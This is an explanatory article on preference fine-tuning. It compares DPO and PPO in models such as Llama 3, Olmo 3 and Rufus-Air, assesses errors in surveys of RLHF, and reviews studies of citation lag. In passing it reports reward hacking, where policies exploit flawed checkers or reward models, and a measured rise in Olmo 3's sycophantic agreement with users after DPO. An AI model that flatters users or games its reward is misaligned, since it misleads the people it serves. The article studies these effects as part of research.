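Llama 3 provides stronger evidence for DPO, because Meta already had a working PPO system and a large supply of human labels. Interconnects' *Llama 3* reported that Meta described using a mixture of best-of-n cloning, DPO and PPO for the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024. Meta had dropped PPO by July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta explored PPO and similar algorithms but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on benchmarks such as IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions about things like length and format.

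They give no numbers for this comparison and don't describe how they tuned PPO. In the introduction, they say that such algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". A team member quoted by Interconnects added an organisational reason, which was that separate groups could work on programming or mathematics at their own pace and feed their data into one simple, repeatable training loop.

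Llama 3's version of DPO was quite different from the offline method that Rafailov and colleagues tested. In each of six rounds, annotators compared answers from two of the latest models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest comparisons. The researchers say this kept the data closer to the policy's own outputs. They also discarded pairs whose answers the annotators had rated as similar. Although DPO replaced reinforcement learning, Meta still trained a reward model on all the accumulated comparisons and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers for supervised fine-tuning.

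The researchers also had to change the loss. They excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, because these appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer and DPO tries to make them both more and less likely. When they left the tokens in, models could repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly. The second change added ordinary SFT on the chosen answer:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}(y_c)$$

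The added term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely, which plain DPO allows as long as the rejected answer falls faster.

Meta's learning rate was 20 times the one used for Zephyr and Tülu 2, although $\beta$ was 0.1 for both Llama 3 and Zephyr. The different learning rate and the altered loss fit the later finding that DPO needs tuning for each new model. Llama 3 is good evidence that repeated DPO on fresh human comparisons works at 405 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about whether offline DPO would have worked as well.

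The Allen Institute made a similar choice for different reasons. In mid-2024 its researchers found in a controlled comparison that PPO gave slightly better results than DPO but was many times slower. Tülu 3, which several of the same people built later that year, still used DPO for preference training. A laboratory's use of DPO in a released model therefore doesn't show that it believed DPO gives the best results.

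### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

Tülu 3's developers added a stage after DPO that they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, a program replaces the reward model and checks the model's answers to mathematics problems or similar tasks, although the model can still exploit flaws in a poor checker. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model made the approach popular in early 2025.

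By Lambert's rounded figures, Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A year later the proportions had changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs with DPO, then on about 105,000 prompts with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty. The model also generates many answers to each prompt during reinforcement learning, so the number of prompts understates the work involved.

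Training compute rose as well. The extended reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days in total on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. According to Lambert, the model's scores were still rising when the team had to stop. A typical Zephyr run used between 32 and 64 GPU-hours. The models differ in size and purpose, but a developer willing to use this much compute on reinforcement learning no longer has the same reason to avoid it.

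Developers haven't settled on an order for these stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published checkpoints of several open models. Olmo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage. The Allen Institute also released versions of Olmo 3 trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

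With this many stages, a good final score reveals little about any one of them. Some of the relevant training happens before SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding instructions and worked reasoning to a late phase of pretraining. In a matched test, this raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Two developers could use the same preference algorithm and get very different assistants because their base models had learned different things.

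A training recipe that works well overall can also retain a harmful side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users just to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The title refers to neutral data, so the increase didn't require anyone to prefer flattering answers.

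### Fewer human labels, more written criteria

Meta continued to collect preferences from people for Llama 3. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer to the other and could then edit the preferred one, which produced a third answer ranked above both originals. About 82% of the comparisons involved general English conversation and 7% programming.

AI judgements were still important elsewhere in the recipe. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded programming examples for SFT on correctness and style, and the researchers at first kept only examples that passed both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed the hardest prompts. They then revised some of the difficult examples until they passed. To select for general quality, they combined Llama's ratings with reward-model scores, which often disagreed, and kept an example if either rated it highly.

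Smaller developers had less choice because a sufficiently general human preference dataset cost millions of dollars, according to Interconnects. Zephyr and Tülu 2 used GPT-4's labels. By Olmo 3, about half of the preference pairs needed no judge. The Instruct model's DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs from delta learning, 125,000 pairs involving GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. Delta learning uses a stronger model's answer as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one, on the assumption that the stronger model usually does better.

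The saving had a drawback, which the researchers studying sycophancy measured by training the SFT model on each kind of data separately. Delta learning produced more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged pairs did. The source of the labels can therefore affect behaviour that a general benchmark doesn't test.

Developers now also use written criteria directly as rewards. A rubric lists what a good answer to a prompt must contain or avoid, and an AI judge checks the answer against it. Rubrics resemble the principles in *Constitutional AI*, but a rubric can be specific to one request. In Rufus-Air, a reinforcement learning stage with a rubric judge raised the score on Multi-challenge, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 31.1 to 55.8. This shows that rubrics can work for instructions with fairly clear requirements, but not that they can replace human preferences on matters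 such as the quality of a story.

### Rufus-Air puts RLHF last

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's recipe in unusual detail in *Rufus-Air*. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. Finally, they used RLHF to improve the qualities of open-ended answers that no program can check.

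The researchers ordered the stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. A mathematics checker is hard to exploit, so reasoning came first. A learned reward model is much easier to exploit, and they write that using it last shortens the time it is under optimisation pressure. Moving a stage to the end doesn't by itself reduce the number of training steps in it. The more plausible benefit is that no later stage builds on a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model. But a later stage with reliable rewards might repair some of the damage, and the researchers didn't compare the two orders.

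The RLHF stage used GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2. Chang and colleagues preferred online training to DPO so that the reward model would score the policy's own answers, but they report no DPO run. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and ignored its human labels. Amazon commissioned no new annotation, but the training relied indirectly on human judgements, because Skywork's developers had used about 100,000 of them to build their training data.

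Answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without a matching gain in usefulness, so the researchers lowered the reward for overlong answers that the reward model scored positively. During the stage with this penalty, the win rate on the newer version of Arena-Hard, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The other benchmarks monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points. The published results include no run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

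The choice of prompts mattered too. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably harmed programming and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were hard for the reward model to score. With them, the policy's reward rose only slowly and its scientific reasoning got worse. These results fit the earlier evidence that a reward model has to suit the prompts it will score.

Rufus-Air beat the developer's assistant version of GLM-4.5-Air on nearly every benchmark, but the developer's version scored higher on creative writing, 60.3% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. They say they chose the order of their training stages partly because of earlier experiments and partly because of the compute they had, and call it "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal".

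## What surveys said and what was known when they said it

Few developers have the resources to compare training methods, so many learn what works from survey articles, which condense dozens or hundreds of papers. A survey can mislead readers even when the experiments behind it were sound, by omitting the conditions attached to a result or repeating a claim already shown to be wrong.

Most of the examples here come from four surveys. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers robotics and games as well as language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the language-model literature paper by paper. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie and colleagues, 2025) covers topics from fine-tuning to model compression. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical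 Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) introduces the subject to statisticians.

Surveys take time to write and can't fairly be expected to include the latest papers, so the fourth column of the table lists only results that were public at least six months before the survey's date (by September 2024 for a survey from March 2025). The last column shows whether the survey accurately reported a single study, stated a narrow result as a general one, or made a claim that earlier work had already contradicted. The table covers only a few texts, so it can't show how common each fault is.

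| Survey | Claim | Evidence cited | Public six months earlier | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues, December 2023 | Training a policy without a reward model "has been practiced only rarely so far" | None for how rare it was | The DPO paper (May 2023), but no widely noticed DPO model | Accurate |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, December 2023 | Learning the objective from human feedback "fosters robust training" | None | Overoptimisation with human judges (2020) and a simulated one (October 2022) | Holds only if the reward model keeps being updated |
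| Wang and colleagues, July 2024 | RLAIF "achieved comparable performance to RLHF" on summaries and helpful dialogue | Lee and colleagues | No contradiction known | Accurate report of one study |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2024 | AI judges "tended to favor verbose responses, even when no additional information was provided" | The AlpacaEval software | GPT-4 failed only 2 of Zheng and colleagues' 23 padding tests (June 2023) | Narrow result stated as general |
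| Tie and colleagues, March 2025 | RLAIF can be "comparable to or even superior to RLHF" | "Empirical studies", with one reference | Lee and colleagues' evidence covered three tasks | Narrow result stated as general |
| Tie and colleagues, March 2025 | DPO avoids "the dependencies of the Bradley-Terry model" | Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper | The derivation in the DPO paper (May 2023) | Already contradicted |
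| Tie and colleagues, March 2025 | PPO helped by "mitigating overfitting to noisy feedback" | The paper that introduced PPO | Quality fell under heavy PPO training with human judges (2020 and 2023) | Already contradicted |
| *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026 | A theorem about coverage "explains" PPO's advantage on data that lack diversity | Song and colleagues | Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled data (2024) | Narrow result stated as general |
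| Liu and colleagues, April 2026 | RLAIF "can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue" | Lee and colleagues | No contradiction known | Accurate report of one study |
| Liu and colleagues, April 2026 | Accuracy on held-out comparisons is "not, by itself, sufficient to guarantee good downstream alignment" | Two papers on reward hacking | Frick and colleagues (2024) and Razin and colleagues (2025) agree | Accurate |

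### One experiment, three descriptions

Three of the surveys describe what appears to be the same experiment, Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI and human labels. Wang and colleagues reported that AI and human feedback did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, and that AI feedback did better on harmlessness. They also passed on the observations that, in summarization, the RLHF model sometimes invented facts where the RLAIF model did not, and that the RLAIF model's summaries were sometimes less coherent. They included Lee and colleagues' warning that nobody had checked whether these patterns held at scale.

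Tie and colleagues wrote that, according to human raters, RLAIF can perform as well as RLHF or even better, but they didn't say on which tasks. They credited "empirical studies" but cited only one. In Lee and colleagues' results, only the harmlessness test supports the claim that RLAIF can do better, and in that test the people who labelled the training data followed different instructions from the people who judged the final answers.

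In their next sentence, Tie and colleagues add that RLAIF beats SFT even when the labeller is no larger than the policy. That is also true, but it comes from a separate experiment; in the main comparison with RLHF, the labeller was much larger than the policy. Readers could conclude from the two sentences together that a small model labels training data as well as people do, which neither experiment showed.

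A year later, Liu and colleagues named the tasks again and wrote only that the results "suggest" parity. They treated the AI labeller as a stand-in for human choices and asked how closely it matches people and how its biases affect the trained model. The claim therefore didn't simply get looser with each survey. The loosest version came from the survey with the widest scope, which had the least room to discuss any one experiment.

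### Whether DPO depends on the Bradley-Terry model

The clearest error concerns what DPO assumes. Tie and colleagues write that DPO avoids both the difficulty of fitting a reward model and any dependence on the Bradley-Terry model. They are right about the reward model, but their own derivation depends on Bradley-Terry. A few paragraphs later, they express the reward in terms of the policy and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the DPO loss. Without that formula, the derivation would give no probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, and so no loss to minimise.

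They may have confused fitting a reward model with assuming that hidden rewards exist. DPO still makes that assumption. A developer who thinks DPO doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption has no reason to expect trouble when one answer wins every comparison, or to consider a loss such as IPO that avoids it.

Wang and colleagues had explained the point correctly eight months earlier, when they summarized the paper that introduced IPO. According to that paper, RLHF assumes that a score for each answer can stand in for preferences between pairs, and that a reward model trained on such scores will also work on new answers from the policy. DPO removes the second assumption but keeps the first. Liu and colleagues also list the Bradley-Terry model among the assumptions that DPO inherits.

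Tie and colleagues also idealise DPO's training data, describing a process in which the reference model writes several answers to each prompt and human annotators compare them. Few of the influential early models followed this recipe. Zephyr and Tülu 2 learned from other models' answers with labels from GPT-4, and the summaries in the original DPO paper also came from a different model. Their account omits that DPO's training answers often come from sources other than the reference model, which later experiments identified as a major reason DPO can fall behind PPO.

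### A comparison cited for a side result

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO beats DPO in all cases. Wang and colleagues cited that paper in their survey three months later, so the six-month allowance for missing recent results doesn't apply. They cited it as evidence that DPO is "particularly sensitive to distribution shifts" between the starting model's answers and the preference data, and recommended repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers as a remedy. In that passage, they didn't mention which method won.

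In the next paragraph, they note that the original DPO paper tested DPO mostly on simple tasks, and they call for tests on more complex ones. The study they had just cited included competitive programming problems, and DPO solved none of them.

Even so, the finding they kept has held up better than the one they left out. The difference between the training answers and the policy's own became the leading explanation for DPO's weaker results, while PPO did not always beat DPO in later comparisons.

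Kaufmann and colleagues had suggested part of that explanation in December 2023. They said one benefit of a separate reward model is that it lets a system learn from behaviour nobody has labelled. Five months later, Tang and colleagues found this kind of benefit in language models, when online training beat offline training without any new human judgments.

Two surveys from 2026 give less complete explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* bases its explanation on coverage, although Tang and colleagues had already shown, using shuffled data, that coverage alone usually isn't enough.

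Liu and colleagues write that the choice between DPO and RLHF depends on how expressive the models are, how much data is available and how badly the assumptions fit. This is a fair summary of the theory they cite, which includes Shi and colleagues' analysis. But it omits the factor with the strongest support from experiments, which is whether the training answers come from the current policy. A statistician who learned the subject from this passage might spend months improving the estimator when generating new answers would help more.

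### Variants reviewed one paper at a time

Wang and colleagues aimed to summarise each paper so fully that readers "may not need to read the papers themselves". Their summaries of the many DPO variants describe one success after another. They report that RSO, which selects training answers using a reward model, beat DPO on several measures, including human evaluation. They say that β-DPO, which adjusts the strength of the KL constraint from batch to batch, "consistently outperforms" DPO, with gains of more than 10% on a dialogue dataset. TDPO, which works token by token, also beat DPO in its inventors' experiments.

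A survey can describe every paper correctly and still leave a false impression. Suppose that 20 teams each invent a variant that is exactly as good as DPO and test it once. About ten will see their variant win by luck. If the other teams don't publish, the literature will contain about ten wins and no losses, and a survey of it will suggest that almost any change improves DPO. Uneven tuning makes this worse, because inventors have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline.

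Wang and colleagues questioned some of the evidence for sDPO and IPO. sDPO is a variant of DPO that splits the preference data into parts and trains on them in turn. Its inventors reported results on four benchmarks and said they left out two others because these required the model to generate answers. Wang and colleagues were not convinced and asked whether sDPO might harm performance on such tasks. They also pointed out that the evidence for IPO came from a basic mathematical example and that the method still needed testing on language tasks.

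*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reran several variants in one common setup and found that ORPO's lead depended on the starting model. A survey limited to each inventor's own results could not have shown this. Rerunning methods takes far more work than summarising them, and the choice of settings can still favour one method, but rerunning avoids the problem of unreported failures for the variants included.

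Liu and colleagues provide a public code demonstration that runs the main training steps with both PPO and DPO. It lets readers see how the methods differ in practice, but Liu and colleagues don't present it as a test of which is better.

### Descriptions of overoptimisation

Surveys handle the danger of overoptimisation unevenly. In a short history of the field, Tie and colleagues credit PPO with reducing overfitting to noisy feedback. The KL penalty and PPO's clipped updates do slow a policy's drift, which may be what they meant. But the summarisation study of 2020 and AlpacaFarm in 2023 had both found much the same problem in PPO training, where heavy training eventually made answers worse according to human judges.

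Kaufmann and colleagues say that human feedback fosters robust training, provided the reward function is refined as the agent learns. Their survey concentrates on systems that keep collecting feedback during training, as Anthropic did with its weekly updates. The claim doesn't extend to a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset, as in many open projects. They also say that researchers disagree about how well RLHF solves the problem of misaligned objectives.

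They say another advantage of a separate reward model is that researchers can evaluate it in isolation. This was reasonable in December 2023, three months before RewardBench appeared. Later tests showed that researchers can use such evaluations to identify poor reward models, but often not to choose among good ones.

Liu and colleagues give the fullest explanation. They write the true quality of an answer as

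$$u(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\varepsilon$ is its error. A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause trouble, because training seeks out the answers it overrates. They do not repeat Gao and colleagues' formula as a general law, and they warn that choosing the best of more answers may increase the risk.

Their explanation has a sign error, though. They say training can concentrate on answers for which $\varepsilon$ is "systematically large and positive", but they define $\varepsilon$ as true quality minus the reward model's score, which makes it negative for an overrated answer. For example, an answer with a true quality of 0.2 and a score of 0.9 has $\varepsilon = 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. The argument is otherwise correct, but a reader who built a correction from the stated sign would penalise the wrong answers.

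They also recommend averaging several reward models, so that the policy depends less on the "idiosyncratic error" of any one. That wording is accurate, because averaging removes only mistakes that the models don't share. But they leave out the ensemble failures that two of their own sources, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues, had reported in 2023.

### Copied errors and later corrections

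Some errors don't fit any of the three categories because they are transcription mistakes. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that Anthropic found a linear trend between the reward and the KL divergence during training. The Anthropic paper, by Bai and colleagues, had reported a roughly linear relation between the reward and the square root of the KL divergence. If a reward gain of 1 takes a KL divergence of 4, a gain of 2 takes 16 under the relation in the paper but only 8 under the one in the survey.

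Wang and colleagues also give InstructGPT's size as 1.3 billion parameters and contrast it with Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion, whose benchmark scores rose with preference training instead of falling. But InstructGPT came in several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, so model size explains the difference between the two companies' results less well than the contrast suggests.

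Two surveys misclassify Google's RLAIF in the same way. Wang and colleagues sort methods by 13 properties in a large table. Tie and colleagues use eight of these properties in their own table, with similar abbreviations and many of the same methods, so they probably drew on the earlier one. Both tables mark RLAIF as "off-policy", meaning it learns from answers generated earlier. But Lee and colleagues trained with a version of REINFORCE, which learns from answers the current policy has just written. The two teams could have made the same mistake independently, but copying seems more likely. If so, the agreement between the surveys adds no evidence.

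Wang and colleagues have since revised and retitled their survey. The later version, which cites papers from 2026, correctly places RLAIF among the on-policy methods. In 2024, they wrote that "Direct RLHF" outperformed "Distilled RLHF" in Lee and colleagues' study, although both methods used AI feedback. They have now changed "RLHF" to "RLAIF" in both names. Their three conclusions about the study are otherwise almost unchanged.

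The revision also reflects a broader change in how researchers understand preference training. The 2024 version treated RLHF with PPO, RLAIF and direct methods such as DPO as separate families. The revision groups RLHF, RLAIF and iterated DPO together because all three learn from the current policy's answers, and it treats offline DPO separately. This grouping fits the experiments better, since they found that learning from the current policy's answers often matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO. The revision also warns that papers use incompatible measures of success, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable.

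Lambert's textbook has a similar advantage because he revises it online. It can include the later finding that DPO needs a low learning rate, which a survey completed in the summer of 2023 and never updated would lack. But two people can cite the same book for different statements, so a citation needs the date of the version.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that AI judges favour wordy answers. In the later version they made the claim broader but no more careful, writing that both AI judges and human annotators tend to prefer longer or better-formatted answers "regardless of content". People do often vote for longer answers, but LMSYS had warned in 2024 that length may correlate with quality in such votes.

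## Measurements of delay in research on language models

Surveys go out of date partly because research on language models moves faster than people can write about it. Several recent studies measure how far tests of finished models lag behind the newest models, mostly in medicine and other applied fields. None of them covers surveys of preference fine-tuning, so they can't show how many surveys of DPO or RLAIF are out of date.

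### How old the tested models are

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) analysed 1,845 publications that compared language models or scored them against a standard. About 88% were journal articles, and 77% concerned health. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the paper's first appearance online. The median was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

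| Year | Median age (days) | Median age, only models released since 2023 (days) | Papers that appeared after the model's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 201 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 428.5 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 532.5 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 523 | 97.0% |

The rise in delay after 2023 was partly unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a study of it published in 2023 could show a delay of 13 months at most. The sampling also changed, since nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing systematic reviews and nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches. The median hardly changed between the last two years, which are a better guide. But developers now release models so often that a delay of the same length leaves almost every paper at least one version behind.

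Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, found a similar acceleration in scientists' use of models as research tools. Across 62 models and about 108,000 citing papers, with each later release year, the time to peak use was 27% shorter and the period of use above half the peak was 23% shorter. The method may explain some of this, because the data end in 2025 and a model released in 2023 could enter the estimate only if its use had peaked within about two years.

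In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in capability between tested and newer models, which age in days doesn't show. They searched a database for publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and, from 112,303 candidates, kept 18,574 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, they compared the tested models with the best one available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

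Only part of this gap is delay. Researchers often test a small, cheap version of a model, which is behind the best version on the day both come out. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who record dates also choose better models. It could also be because the estimated dates are too late, in which case some of the other papers were compared with models that didn't exist when the tests were run.

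### When an old result misleads

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) argues that old studies become misleading because of this kind of wording. A statement of GPT-4o's score on a test in September 2024 stays true, but a present-tense claim that "large language models" get that score becomes less reliable with each new release, even though the experiment was sound.

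Iacono audited 40 studies from July 2025 to July 2026, chosen for variety rather than at random. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days overall, 395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only seven studies identified the exact version tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Few of these studies let a reader check whether a result still holds, but the sample is too small and selective to describe the field.

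Iacono expects scores and rankings to go out of date quickly, and patterns of error to last longer in some cases. Of the six claims about preference fine-tuning, the one about AI judges is the most likely to go out of date, because it describes the behaviour of particular models. Developers no longer use the two judges that clearly failed the original padding test. An experiment with better tuning or larger models can overturn a comparison of DPO with PPO, but the release of a new model doesn't.

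### Recent references and old claims

Researchers who work on reward models mostly cite recent papers. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, sampled up to 300 papers a year on reward models and up to 300 a year on evaluation metrics, which are also used to score generated text but have been studied for longer. In the reward-model papers, 62.2% of citations were to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in the metrics papers. The figure for papers on AI judges was 68.5%, but the sample contained few of them. Gehrmann found the papers by keyword and warns against reading too much into the exact values.

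Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 preprints and found that the average age of a reference in AI subfields also fell, from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. They attribute the fall to the speed at which these fields produce new results.

Old reference lists are therefore an unlikely explanation for outdated claims about preference fine-tuning. But a claim with recent references can still be outdated, because researchers can publish a result and contradict it within two years. A March 2025 paper that cited the May 2023 DPO paper as proof that DPO matches PPO would count as citing recent work, even though Xu and colleagues had published contrary results in April 2024.

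Researchers can also miss useful older results when they cite only new work and rarely cite other fields. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields Gehrmann studied. The makers of one reward-model benchmark concluded that hard translation examples required more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on those examples. It chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did worse on translations into English.

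### Delay before and after submission

Most of the delay occurs before a journal receives the manuscript. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could separate the time before receipt from the time after. The tested model was already a median of 299 days old on receipt, and publication took a median of 137 days more, so instant peer review would have removed only about a third of the typical delay. Of the 494 articles that appeared after a successor's release, 398 (80.6%) had also reached the journal after that release.

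The earlier period includes choosing a model, running the study, writing it up and perhaps being rejected elsewhere, and the dates don't show how long each step took. The models tested in preprints had a median age of 218 days when the preprints were posted, so preprints also lag, though by less.

Journal delay explains even less in preference fine-tuning, where most of the influential papers first appeared as preprints. Contrary results were often public for months before a survey repeated the original claim.

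### Citing the first paper and not the replication

Evidence from other sciences suggests that citation habits change slowly after a failed replication. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and the gap persisted after the failures were published. Only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

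Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputed the first of these results because the original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In the data, the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Using a model that allows the variance to exceed the mean and follows citations year by year, Raff found no relation between replication and citations in the three original fields. In machine learning, papers whose results other researchers could reproduce received more citations.

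That is encouraging, but it addresses a different problem from the one in preference fine-tuning. A paper can be fully reproducible and still be cited for more than it showed. Repeating the DPO paper's experiments might well give the same results, but the broader claim that others drew from them failed in later tests.

Raff's reanalysis also does not change the 12% figure. A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), supports the view that correction happens but is weak. It compared citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication, and estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the effect grew with time. Retraction cuts citations to less than half, according to *Self-correction in science*. But nobody has reason to retract a sound experiment because later work narrowed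 its conclusion, so claims that need only a qualification get, at best, the weaker correction that follows a failed replication.

AI tools may strengthen the habit of citing the most prominent paper, which in preference fine-tuning is usually the one that first made the claim. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references supplied by ten language models. The references that were real had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, whereas typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found in experiments that models also prefer more recent work, so the bias is towards prominent papers rather than old ones.

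### Copying from earlier papers

A survey writer can also take a claim from another survey without going back to the experiment. Shared mistakes are the best evidence of this. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a study of a well-known book with an error in one of its references. Of the later papers in the study, 23% repeated the error, which suggests that their authors copied the reference from the book. In another case, two sociologists made three errors when quoting a passage, and six of seven later papers that cited them and quoted the passage repeated all three.

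Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for changes in meaning rather than misprints. They matched about 13 million citing sentences with the most similar claim in the cited paper and used a trained model to score the similarity from 1 to 5. Papers described an original study less faithfully when they also cited an intermediary paper that had cited it. The less faithful the intermediary's account was, the less faithful the later paper's account was. Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect". A low score doesn't always indicate an error, since a writer may reasonably summarise a result for a different purpose.

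Their main example shows how much harm can result when a finding is repeated without its conditions. A short letter from 1980 reported on opioid use among hospital patients. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, often as evidence that opioids were safe to prescribe, but fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Claims about preference fine-tuning have also been repeated without their conditions, such as the tasks on which RLAIF equalled RLHF.

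Chen and colleagues also found that authors describe recent, freely available papers from their own field more faithfully. Papers on preference fine-tuning usually meet all three conditions, so such errors may be less common there than in science as a whole.

### Surveys written in bulk

Language models have made it much easier to write a survey from other surveys. In their position paper *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) counted 10,063 computer science preprints from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. The number grew every year, faster from about 2022, and so did the average score from a detector of AI-written text. They also found more than five reviews of one new software protocol posted within about a month.

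Lin and colleagues also compared ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic and found that pairs of surveys shared 60% to 70% of their references on average. They regard this as a possible sign of a common AI source. It is weak evidence without a comparison group, because careful experts writing about the same narrow topic should also cite many of the same papers. They also warn that AI-written surveys could start citing each other and so make poor claims look well supported. That is plausible given the telephone effect, but they didn't measure it.

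On 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. Its stated reason, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, is that AI has made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". 404 Media reported that arXiv considered many of the reviews little more than annotated bibliographies.

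The rule may only partly achieve its purpose. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined about 138,000 computer science papers and found that the difference in AI-written text between reviews and other papers varied widely by subfield, with no difference in some. The rule also has a greater effect on topics where reviews are common, such as education and political science.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that peer reviewers may reject papers that disagree with the consensus. It gives a simple model of a literature in which some papers repeat an AI system's wrong answer. Let $s$ be the share of papers that rely on the AI, $q$ the probability that a careful paper is right, and $r$ the probability that reviewers accept a dissenting paper. A summary that follows the majority of published papers is correct only if

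$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

If careful papers are right 90% of the time and every dissenting paper is published, the summary can tolerate up to 44% of papers repeating the AI. That limit falls to 26% if reviewers reject half of the dissenting papers.

This is a good argument for keeping preprint servers open to new experiments, and arXiv's rule still allows them. The studies that contradicted early claims about DPO reported original results, so they could still appear without review. For surveys, the more likely problem is delay, because they now have to be accepted before they can appear on arXiv and they become dated in the meantime.

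### Remedies and how they have worked

The easiest remedy is to include dates and conditions in the claim itself. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model was tested, when and with what settings. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers they examined give the date of testing. Iacono suggests stating, when a paper is accepted, how the available models have changed since the tests, and repeating part of the study if the conclusion might have changed. There is no evidence yet that either proposal leads readers to better conclusions. A survey could likewise give the tasks, model sizes and date behind each claim in a few extra words.

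Lin and colleagues want to replace one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys", which a community would keep under version control, with automatic updates and human editors. Wang and colleagues' revised survey shows that updating can correct errors. Medicine has tried this on a larger scale with "living" systematic reviews, and the main difficulty has been keeping them up to date. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* followed 25 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Thirteen never received an update, eight received one, and only four received more.

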